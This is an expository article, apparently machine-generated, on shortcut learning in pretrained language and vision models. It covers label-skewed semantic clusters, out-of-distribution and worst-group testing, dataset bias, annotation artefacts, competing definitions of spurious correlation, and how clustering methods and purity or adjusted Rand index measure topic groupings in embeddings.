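# Clusters in training data as shortcuts in pretrained language and vision models

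## What are shortcuts, clusters and out-of-distribution tests?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model learns a rule that works on its training data but is not the rule it was meant to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. It does well on ordinary farm photographs but fails on a cow standing on a beach. Much of the research on shortcuts concerns visible surface cues like grass, including backgrounds, textures and single words. A more recent suggestion is that meaning can also act as a shortcut. Many text and image classifiers start from a pretrained model, which places inputs with similar meaning close together. If most of the training examples in one cluster of similar inputs happen to have the same label, the classifier may learn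 to recognise the cluster instead of learning the task.

### From a review to a label

A pretrained model is a neural network already trained on a large, general collection of text or images. BERT, which Google published in 2018, is a widely used one for text. Suppose a developer wants a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The developer feeds each review to the pretrained model, which returns a vector, or list, of several hundred numbers called the review's embedding. A second, much smaller component, the classification head, turns the embedding into a label. In symbols, the pretrained model is a function g from inputs to points in a high-dimensional space, and the head is a function f from those points to labels.

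The developer can freeze the pretrained model and train only the head, or fine-tune, which means adjusting the pretrained model's own parameters along with the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that fine-tuning did better on test data that resembled the training data, but could do worse than training only a linear head when the test data were very different. Fine-tuning also changes the embeddings, which stay fixed in a frozen model, so the clusters may differ before and after training.

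Either way, the usual training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over the N training examples.

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not depend on why a prediction is right. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) says that language models of the time came to rely on shortcuts through ERM on biased datasets.

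A semantic cluster is a set of inputs whose embeddings lie close together. A clustering algorithm finds such sets from the embeddings alone. A concept, such as "food" or "furniture", is a name that a person or a language model supplies, and a cluster may not match one neatly.

### Rules that fit the data

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a simple shortcut by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the position of each shape and ignore its appearance.

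At least three rules would have separated those training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favored shape. Geirhos and colleagues therefore classify decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change in some systematic way. The intended solution still works after such a change.

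A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but not on the task as intended. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. For example, a classifier that only distinguished food reviews from furniture reviews would suit a shop that wanted to route reviews to the right department.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) say in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if it fails when the data distribution changes, others if its link to the label is not causal, and others if small adversarial changes to the input can destroy it. The first definition suits clusters best, because the claim about clusters concerns accuracy on different data.

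### Two hundred reviews

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a sentiment classifier on 200 reviews from an online shop. The embeddings of the reviews form two clusters, one of food reviews and one of furniture reviews.

| Cluster | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Furniture | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The clusters are label-skewed, meaning that nine in ten reviews in each cluster have the same label. You can't see this skew from the label totals, because there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews overall.

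Suppose a crude rule calls every food review positive and every furniture review negative, regardless of what the customer thought. It still gets 180 of the 200 reviews right, or 90%. On new reviews where each cluster is half positive and half negative, it scores 50%, no better than chance. If the skew is reversed, so that food reviews are mostly negative and furniture reviews mostly positive in the same proportions, it scores 10%.

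The opinion a review expresses is the core feature, meaning the one that determines the label in the intended task. Li and colleagues define a feature as core if any two inputs have the same value of the feature if and only if they have the same label. Cluster membership does not meet this definition, because the food cluster alone contains 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of reviews with different labels.

The link between food and "positive" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a spurious correlation as a label y and an attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data. In the example, P(positive | food) is 0.9 and P(positive) is 0.5, so the pair meets this definition. The definition is too broad on its own because core features also meet it. For example, reviews full of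 praise are positive far more often than average. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the definition by requiring that the link be present in the training data and absent from the test data.

A correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it, and Ravuru and Srivastava test for this separately. One of their datasets, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but that doesn't show whether a trained model uses the word. To find out, they edited suspicious patterns out of the sentences while preserving the relation between them, and measured whether the predictions changed. They confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of 10 such patterns and that RoBERTa, a later variant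 of BERT, relied on 6, although both models had trained on the same data. The counts of 90 and 10 in the example therefore show only that a shortcut is available.

### Testing on other data

Du and colleagues write the difference between the two kinds of test in two lines. X stands for inputs and Y for labels.

In-distribution (ID): P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y)

Out-of-distribution (OOD): P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y)

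Researchers commonly set aside a random part of the dataset for testing, which gives an ID test. This test cannot reveal that a model uses the cluster rule, because the rule scores about 90% on it.

OOD is a broad term because distributions can differ in many ways. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two common cases in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. In domain generalisation, the test data come from sources absent from the training data, as when tissue slides come from a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in different proportions. The 200 reviews are an example of subpopulation shift. They form four groups, one for each combination of cluster and label, and the three tests above differ only in how common each group is.

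| Test data | Food, positive | Food, negative | Furniture, positive | Furniture, negative | Accuracy of cluster rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same skew as training | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 90% |
| Balanced clusters | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reversed skew | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | 10% |

A classifier's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the groups, weighted by each group's share of the test data. The cluster rule is always right on positive food reviews and negative furniture reviews and always wrong on the rest, so its accuracy equals the combined share of those two groups. A classifier that responded only to the opinion would score 100% in every group, so changing the groups' shares would not affect its accuracy.

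Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size, so changing the groups' proportions can't push it below the accuracy of the worst group. This worst-group accuracy is the standard measure in work on subpopulation shift. For the cluster rule it is 0%, even on test data where the rule's average accuracy is 90%.

Gaps of this kind occur in real models. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An image classifier trained by ERM got 97.3% of test images right on average but 60.0% in its worst group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious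 Correlations*, found that worst-group accuracy depended heavily on how often bird and background matched in training. It was 73.8% when they matched in 95% of images and 91.9% when they matched in 50%, so that the background carried no information.

Researchers have to define the groups before they can compute worst-group accuracy. This was easy for Waterbirds because its creators chose the backgrounds themselves, but semantic clusters don't come with group labels.

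### Three things that can be out of balance

"Imbalance" is ambiguous in this literature, because a dataset can be uneven in its labels overall, in the sizes of its clusters, or in the labels within a cluster. Each row below shows one of these, with the 200 reviews rearranged.

| What is uneven | Food, positive | Food, negative | Furniture, positive | Furniture, negative | Positive among food reviews | Positive overall |
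|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels overall | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Cluster sizes | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Labels within a cluster | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 50% |

Uneven labels overall can push a classifier towards predicting "positive" everywhere. Uneven cluster sizes leave it with few furniture reviews to train on, so it may handle them poorly. Neither imbalance makes the cluster useful for predicting the label. Only uneven labels within a cluster make "this cluster means this label" a useful rule when the totals are balanced, so only they bear on the claim about clusters.

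Comparing the last two columns shows whether a cluster is skewed. When 80% of all reviews are positive, a food cluster that is 80% positive is typical, even though it looks skewed on its own.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues treat the three as separate types of shift, which they call class imbalance, attribute imbalance and spurious correlation. They trained more than 10,000 models and found that existing remedies helped with some types but not others, so success against uneven label totals is little evidence that a remedy will work on skewed clusters. Real datasets mix the types, which makes them harder to interpret than the table. The researchers find all three in Waterbirds, and its low worst-group accuracy is not due only to the backgrounds.

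### The claim about clusters

Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) argue in *SCISSOR* that a semantic cluster can itself serve as a shortcut. Their example is a shop whose food reviews are all positive and never mention ice cream. If a customer then writes a negative review of ice cream, its embedding will probably land among the food reviews, and the classifier will probably label it positive. This case is harder than the example with 200 reviews, where the training data include ten negative food reviews. Here they include none, so a test on ice cream goes beyond subpopulation shift.

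Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci write that earlier research blamed shortcuts on superficial features such as words and pixels and regarded semantic features as the robust alternative. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to identify and demonstrate, in theory and by experiment, that an uneven distribution of meaning can also cause shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava describe a 2022 method by Sohoni and colleagues that already clustered a classifier's internal representations to find groups for robust training. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci add the causal claim that label skew inside the clusters of a pretrained model's embeddings lowers accuracy on data without that skew.

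They turn it into a prediction about two sets of data, one from clusters with skewed labels, which they call imbalanced clusters, and one from clusters with balanced labels. They discard examples at random until the two sets are equally large and each has balanced labels in total, so that uneven label totals don't affect the comparison. A classifier trained on the set from imbalanced clusters should score higher on test data from imbalanced clusters than from balanced ones. A classifier trained on the other set should do about equally well on both. The second prediction is needed because a drop in accuracy on balanced clusters might only mean that their examples are harder to classify.

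## When does a pattern in a dataset count as bias?

If nine in ten food reviews in a dataset are positive, the shop may have deleted complaints about its food, or customers may have liked it. The counts would be the same in either case. Calling the pattern a bias requires either something to compare the dataset with or an argument about what the labels should depend on, and researchers have tried both.

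### Guessing where a picture came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, reasoned that if twelve popular photograph collections all sampled the same visual world, it should be very hard to tell which collection a photograph came from. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each collection to identify the source. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

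The classifier's success was partly to be expected, because some collections specialised in street scenes and others in single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five collections. The classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed between collections. For example, Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

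Being able to tell which dataset an image came from does no harm by itself, so *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* also trained classifiers to find cars using one dataset and tested them on five others. The average score fell from 53.4% on the dataset used for training to 27.5% on the others. The size of the drop varied widely. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. When the task was to find people, the classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on their own, because two of the others were easy. A change in score between datasets therefore reflects both bias and the difficulty of the test.

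Torralba and Efros suggested several causes of dataset bias. Selection bias, the closest of these to a label-skewed cluster, means that the people who build a dataset favour certain kinds of images. Capture bias comes from photographers taking similar pictures of the same object. Label bias arises when annotators draw category boundaries differently, as with "grass" and "lawn". Negative set bias means that the examples of "not a car" are too narrow a sample of everything that isn't a car. They also admitted that nobody can measure a dataset's bias exactly, because that would require comparing the dataset with the real visual world, and any sample of that world would be another dataset.

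Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, using collections meant to be larger and more varied. Their main test used YFCC, CC and DataComp, which each contain between 12 million and a billion internet images. After training on a million images from each collection, a modern neural network correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

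As a control, Liu and He drew three fake "datasets" at random from YFCC. Networks could memorise which training image belonged to which set, but on new images they did no better than chance. The real collections must therefore differ systematically. Liu and He also took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its embeddings. The classifier identified an image's dataset with 76.2% accuracy, so the embeddings contained a good deal of information about where an image came from, although the network had not been trained to distinguish datasets.

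### Is the difference one of meaning?

What the networks recognise is less clear. Liu and He blurred, recoloured and shrank the images, and accuracy stayed above 75% in all but the harshest test. They took this to mean that the networks used more than low-level traces such as compression artefacts.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to isolate the meaning of the images by having a model write a one-sentence caption for each and training a text classifier to name the source from the caption alone. The classifier scored 63.8%, or 66.1% with paragraph-long captions, compared with 82.0% for a network trained on the images themselves. Classifiers given only unnamed object outlines scored 73.2%, and those given only the average colour of each image scored 48.5%. They concluded that differences in meaning and in shape both help a lot in telling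 the sources apart.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that most of the signal comes from image resolution. The collections' images originally differ in size, and resizing them to one format leaves faint traces of the original size. To test this, they generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and fed them to three networks trained on the naming task. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp.

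They also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a resized copy of it, and accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. This is weaker evidence than the textures, because resizing blurs edges. A difference image therefore probably still shows the outlines of objects, and Zeng and colleagues had found that outlines alone reveal the source fairly often.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose clustering as a better measure of meaning. They computed image embeddings with DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, grouped them into three clusters without using the dataset names, and then paired the clusters with the datasets as well as possible. Only 46.95% of images fell in the cluster paired with their own dataset. Varying the number of clusters from two to ten didn't fit the datasets much better. They conclude that the datasets differ in meaning far less than the supervised results suggest.

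This probably goes too far. Clustering groups images by their largest differences, such as landscapes versus portraits, so it could miss a smaller but consistent difference between datasets. Image size also can't easily explain the caption results, because captions contain no pixels. Even Saleknia and Sabokrou find some difference in meaning. The correctly clustered images from CC mostly showed people, clothing or indoor scenes, and those from YFCC mostly showed outdoor scenes. Meaning and resolution both seem to matter, but nobody has settled how much each contributes.

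In one check, they used another model to sharpen and enlarge DataComp images without changing the content, then tried to tell the enlarged images from the originals. Clustering the DINOv2 embeddings did no better than chance, at 50.01%, but a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings scored 76.61%. A classification head can therefore use information that the clusters don't reveal, so a classifier that fails outside its training clusters may not have relied on what those clusters mean.

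The collection an example came from becomes a potential shortcut when it correlates with the label. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network identified which of four public collections an X-ray came from almost perfectly, compared with 25% accuracy for random guessing. If one of those collections supplied most of the sick patients in a training set, a network could diagnose many patients correctly just by recognising the collection.

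### Answering with half the question

In the best-known experiments on text, researchers hide part of the input. They use natural language inference, the task in MNLI, where each example consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. For MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. Many saved effort by relying on habits, such as adding "not" or "never" to produce a contradiction.

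In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) called the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without the premise, and it performed well on both datasets. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, the hypothesis-only model clearly beat always predicting the most common label.

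A model can predict many labels from the hypothesis alone. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports a hypothesis-only accuracy of 69.17% on SNLI, where guessing would get about a third. On ANLI, a later dataset whose writers tried to fool a trained model, hypothesis-only models did no better than chance, though they had fairly little training data.

There is a good argument for calling these patterns a bias. "The dog is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others, so a rule that ignores the premise can't be the intended one. The same is true of the cluster rule in the earlier example, because knowing that a review is about food doesn't tell you what the customer thought.

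These experiments measure which shortcuts a dataset makes possible, but a model trained on full inputs may not use them. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) trained models on complete MNLI pairs and removed the premise only at test time. An older type of network still got 45.2% right, while BERT got 35.5%, practically the same as the 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

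That doesn't show that BERT avoids the suspicious patterns, because a missing premise is a strange input and BERT may behave differently when the premise is present. Ravuru and Srivastava's editing test, which kept both sentences, found that BERT did rely on most of the patterns. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, estimated how much each word influenced BERT's predictions on MNLI. In 25.3% of examples, the most influential word was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with a label. This suggests that BERT uses those associations, but many of the words are negations, numbers and other common words, so some overlap would occur by chance.

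### A test built to break the rule

Hiding the premise can't reveal a shortcut that involves both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for one such shortcut. They suspected that models assume a premise implies any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise. This rule often works, but it fails when, for example, the premise is "The lawyer was thanked by the student" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer thanked the student".

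The HANS test set contains 30,000 synthetic sentence pairs. It covers the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words, and two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. BERT and other models trained on MNLI did very badly on the pairs where these rules give the wrong answer.

HANS provides more direct evidence of a shortcut than the hypothesis-only tests because it shows what a trained model does with complete inputs. But researchers have to guess the rule before they can write sentences that break it, which is feasible for word overlap but much harder for a semantic cluster that a clustering algorithm finds and nobody has named.

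### Two meanings of "spurious"

All these experiments assume that some patterns are illegitimate, but researchers disagree about which. In a simple example, "Jonny's movies are great", *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls "great" the decisive feature and "Jonny" a spurious one, and most people would probably agree.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reject that distinction. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every link between a single feature and the label is spurious, including the one between "great" and "positive". A word's contribution depends on its context, as "not great" and "a great disappointment" show. In the ideal dataset, a single feature xᵢ would therefore tell you nothing about the label y:

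P(y | xᵢ) = 1/|Y|

Here |Y| is the number of possible labels, so with two labels the probability is always one half. Such a dataset can still contain something to learn, as a small example shows.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| Good | Positive |
| Not good | Negative |
| Bad | Negative |
| Not bad | Positive |

"Good", "bad" and "not" each occur in one positive and one negative review. No single word predicts the label, but the whole review always determines it, so a classifier has to learn how the words combine.

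Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition fails to distinguish between two properties. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would leave the label the same. "Jonny" can be informative in a dataset where Jonny's films happen to get good reviews, although replacing the name would not change anyone's opinion. In the table above, "not" is uninformative by itself, but adding or removing it always reverses the label.

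Eisenstein also points out that in real text nearly every feature has some correlation with the label. If all these correlations count as spurious, the term no longer helps a developer decide which ones to worry about. He argues that this decision takes knowledge of the subject as well as counting. Gardner and colleagues' test is more practical, since anyone can compute P(y | xᵢ) from a labelled dataset. Eisenstein's is closer to what people usually mean by a shortcut, but it requires judging whether the label would change if the text were different.

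### Food and humour

A cluster is not a single word, so both definitions must be extended somewhat to cover it. If "is about food" counts as a feature, the link between food and "positive" fails the test of Gardner and colleagues, because P(positive | food) is 0.9 in the 200 reviews and should be 0.5. The link also seems to fail Eisenstein's test. Changing "The sofa was awful" to "The soup was awful" would leave the review negative, so the label is invariant to a feature that is informative for the classifier.

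However, the opinion a sentence expresses is not completely independent of its topic. "The soup was cold" is a complaint, but "The beer was cold" usually isn't, so a classifier that ignored topics entirely would make new mistakes. Using the topic is a problem only when the classifier substitutes it for the opinion.

The link between a feature and a label may also hold outside the dataset. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that Yelp reviews tended to be positive about food and negative about service. Yelp users may really like the food more than the service. A classifier that used this pattern would be more accurate on new Yelp reviews overall, but would still tend to misclassify reviews by customers who hated their meal.

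Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CURE*, a paper about controlling such links in a model's embeddings, that some of them should be kept. They give the example of humour in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. Most of the reviews that a language model tagged as humorous were positive, and the paper cites psychological research that associates humorous expression with positive emotion. They also argue that a shortcut is useful when a model will only be used on data like its training data, as when a hospital uses a model trained on its own records.

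Under the definition of Gardner and colleagues, humour is as suspect as food, because a reviewer can be very funny about a terrible film. Eisenstein's test gives a less definite answer, because "humorous" can describe either the reviewer's style or the film. If it describes the style, adding a joke to a hostile review does not change the label, so humour is no better than food. If it means that the reviewer found the film funny, it is part of the opinion, and for a comedy it may be most of it, so changing it could well change the label.

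Kocak and colleagues' evidence is mainly about style, so it doesn't justify treating humour as part of the opinion. It shows that humour is informative in IMDB, and perhaps elsewhere, but not that a positive label depends on it. Their argument about hospitals is stronger because it doesn't rely on that claim. It assumes only that the data will stay the same, which a hospital can check. Even then, average accuracy could hide poor results for patients who don't fit the pattern.

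### Was semantic imbalance a new idea?

SCISSOR (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci) contrasts superficial features with meaning, a distinction that is useful for describing remedies. Removing the word "pizza" from a training set, or balancing it across the labels, does nothing about a test review that mentions a food absent from the training set.

It is less accurate as a description of earlier research. The water behind a waterbird consists of pixels, but it is also part of what the picture means. The selection bias that Torralba and Efros described in 2011 was largely about which subjects datasets contained. Kocak and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the SCISSOR paper, describe a 2019 study by Kumar and colleagues on identifying a writer's native language. The models in that study used topic as a shortcut when they should have learned how people wrote.

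The closest predecessor is a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, first posted in November 2023. In its opening example, which is almost the same as the one in the SCISSOR paper, most training texts about food are positive, and the model then misjudges a negative review of a "Thai steak", a dish absent from those texts. Zhou and colleagues suggest the central idea of the cluster claim, that expressions of one concept have similar embeddings and that a model may learn a shortcut when similar embeddings usually come with one label.

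Zhou and colleagues supported their explanation with a small analysis. They took the words most strongly associated with size, colour and style in a dataset of shoe reviews, and obtained their embeddings from a language model fine-tuned on those reviews. A clustering algorithm sorted the words into four small groups, each of which matched a concept. This showed that related words had similar embeddings, but not that the similarity caused the model's errors. Zhou and colleagues present that causal link as a hypothesis. They also used labels from ChatGPT to measure how models treated texts with and without a given concept.

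Zhou and colleagues identified uneven meaning as a source of shortcuts before Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci did in *SCISSOR*. *CURE*, by the same three researchers and Kocak, credits Zhou and colleagues with introducing the idea of concept-level bias in language processing. *SCISSOR* makes a narrower contribution. It clusters whole inputs, either texts or images, and needs no names for the groups, whereas Zhou and colleagues clustered a short list of words and relied on named concepts to measure bias. *SCISSOR* also offers a mathematical argument for why label skew within a cluster should cause errors, and an experiment that compares skewed clusters with balanced ones.

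They also argue that even after someone has rewritten a dataset to balance concepts one at a time, groups with skewed labels may remain in the embeddings. The four short reviews above show how this could happen with words. "Not" and "good" are each perfectly balanced, but every review that contains both is negative.

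## Do pretrained models group inputs by topic?

The example assumed that the 200 reviews form a food cluster and a furniture cluster. Real embeddings have no groups marked, so a researcher has to run a clustering algorithm and then work out what the members of each cluster have in common. Clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data contain no meaningful ones, as Wright (2022) warns in *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?* Inputs can also lie close together because they share a style, length or opinion rather than a topic.

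### Finding the clusters

The best-known algorithm, k-means, needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts from k provisional centres and puts each embedding in the cluster of the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its cluster and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make this sum small:

Σ ‖g(xᵢ) − μᵢ‖²

Here g(xᵢ) is the embedding of input xᵢ and μᵢ is the centre of its cluster. For four embeddings at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, k-means with k = 2 groups 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, with centres at 1.5 and 9.5. With k = 3 it splits one of these pairs, because it has to produce three clusters.

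A Gaussian mixture model also needs the number of clusters in advance. It describes each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and spread. It gives each embedding a probability of belonging to each cluster, which suits sentences that mix two subjects.

In *SCISSOR*, Yang and colleagues used Markov clustering, which doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance. It models a random walk that is more likely to step between similar inputs, so a walk that starts among the food reviews tends to stay there. The algorithm first computes the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It then rescales each input's similarities into probabilities for the walk's next step, which add up to 1.

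It then alternates two operations, which van Dongen defines in *Graph Clustering via a Discrete Uncoupling Process*. Expansion multiplies the matrix of probabilities by itself, which gives the probabilities for two steps of the walk. Inflation raises every probability to some power and rescales again, which shifts probability from unlikely steps to likely ones.

Suppose there are two food reviews and two furniture reviews. Reviews on the same subject have a similarity of 0.6, and reviews on different subjects have 0.2. The table follows a walker who starts at one of the food reviews, with an inflation power of 2.

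| Stage | Same review | Other food review | Each furniture review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After expansion | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| After inflation | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The total probability of crossing to the furniture reviews is 20% at first, 32% after expansion and 18% after inflation. After six rounds it is about 0.05%, and the matrix has practically separated into two blocks, each of which is a cluster.

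The result depends on the settings. If the similarity between subjects were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the same procedure would put all four reviews in one cluster. Raising the inflation power to 3 would separate them again. Yang and colleagues don't say which power they used, so it is hard to know how fine their clusters are.

### Comparing clusters with topics

If the topics of the inputs are known, the simplest measure of agreement is purity. For each cluster, count the members that belong to its most common topic, then add up these counts and divide by the total number of inputs:

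Purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ

Here nₖⱼ is the number of inputs in cluster k with topic j. Suppose an algorithm sorts ten reviews like this:

| | Food | Furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 4 |

The purity is (4 + 4)/10, or 80%. However, purity tends to rise with the number of clusters. If every review had its own cluster, the purity would be 100%, although the algorithm would have grouped nothing.

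The adjusted Rand index avoids this by counting pairs and correcting for chance:

ARI = (S − E)/(M − E)

S is the number of pairs of inputs that share both a cluster and a topic. If A pairs share a cluster, B pairs share a topic and there are T pairs in total, then E = AB/T is the value of S expected by chance, and M = (A + B)/2. In the table, S is 12, A and B are both 20 and T is 45, so E is about 8.9 and the index is about 0.28. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than expected by chance, as with ten clusters of one review each.

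### Sentences from five sources

The best evidence that pretrained language models group texts by subject comes from Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film and television subtitles, documents on medicines, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They embedded each sentence by averaging the vectors that a pretrained model's last layer produced for its words and word fragments. They then fitted Gaussian mixture models to the 10,000 embeddings without using the source names.

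| Method | Purity with five clusters |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.66% |
| RoBERTa-base | 79.05% |
| GPT-2 | 70.30% |
| XLNet | 55.72% |
| word2vec | 53.65% |
| Topic model (LDA) | 24.31% |
| Random assignment | 15.08% |

GPT-2 and XLNet are language models from the same period as BERT, and word2vec is an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. LDA (latent Dirichlet allocation) infers topics from words that tend to occur in the same texts. It did poorly here, perhaps because it had no pretraining and learned only from the 10,000 sentences, as Aharoni and Goldberg note.

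The figure for random assignment must be wrong or use another definition of purity. With five sources of equal size, the most common source in any cluster makes up at least a fifth of it, so purity can't fall below 20%. BERT's purity is still far above chance.

The figures in the table depend partly on a preparatory step, in which principal component analysis (PCA) reduced the embeddings to the directions in which they vary most. Without that step, BERT still reached 85.74%, but GPT-2 fell to 37.82%. GPT-2's raw embeddings evidently did contain information about the source, since PCA adds none, but the clustering algorithm mostly failed to detect it. Whether a model is found to group inputs by topic therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

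The sentences placed in the wrong clusters show which features the embeddings capture. Many were misplaced for plausible reasons, such as a line of legislation about "viruses and virus-like organisms" that landed in the medical cluster. Other misplacements had little to do with topic. The software cluster included 597 sentences from other sources, 340 of which contained numbers. The subtitles cluster included 372, of which 61.2% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% in the whole collection. Misplaced sentences were also short, averaging 11.62 tokens compared with 20.5 overall.

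So the clusters follow style as well as topic. The five sources differ far more than two kinds of review do. EU legislation and film dialogue have different vocabularies, sentence lengths and grammar, while food and furniture reviews on the same website probably have much the same tone and length. A model that separates legislation from film dialogue so well might still mix up the two kinds of review.

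*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) examines a smaller difference, between the training and test tweets in Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative. The 1.6 million training tweets got their labels from emoticons, which the collectors then deleted. The 359 test tweets mention subjects from a chosen list, and people labelled them by hand. Vargas and colleagues plotted the embeddings along their two main directions of variation. Five of six pretrained models visibly separated the training tweets from the test tweets, although with overlap in some cases. The two sets differ both in subject and in how the collectors found the tweets, so the plots can't show which difference the models picked up. Vargas and colleagues call their method ad hoc and qualitative.

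### How fine-tuning moves words

The word clusters of Zhou and colleagues, which matched the concepts of size, colour and style in shoe reviews, go down to a finer level. To choose the words, they computed how much more often each word t occurred with a concept c than it would by chance:

PMI(t, c) = log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c)) ]

This is the pointwise mutual information, and they kept the ten words with the highest values for each concept. The words for size included "small", "sizing" and "9m", those for colour included "camel" and "champagne", and those for style included "vibe" and "frumpy". The model was a DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, that they had already fine-tuned to predict the reviews' ratings. They used fewer than 30 words and did not compare the model with itself before fine-tuning. The similarity between the words could therefore come from pretraining, fine-tuning, or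 both.

Fine-tuning can rearrange the embeddings a great deal. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows this with "book" and "movie", two words that RoBERTa places close together. The paper fine-tunes RoBERTa on Amazon reviews filtered so that every review with "book" is positive and every review with "movie" is negative. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable".

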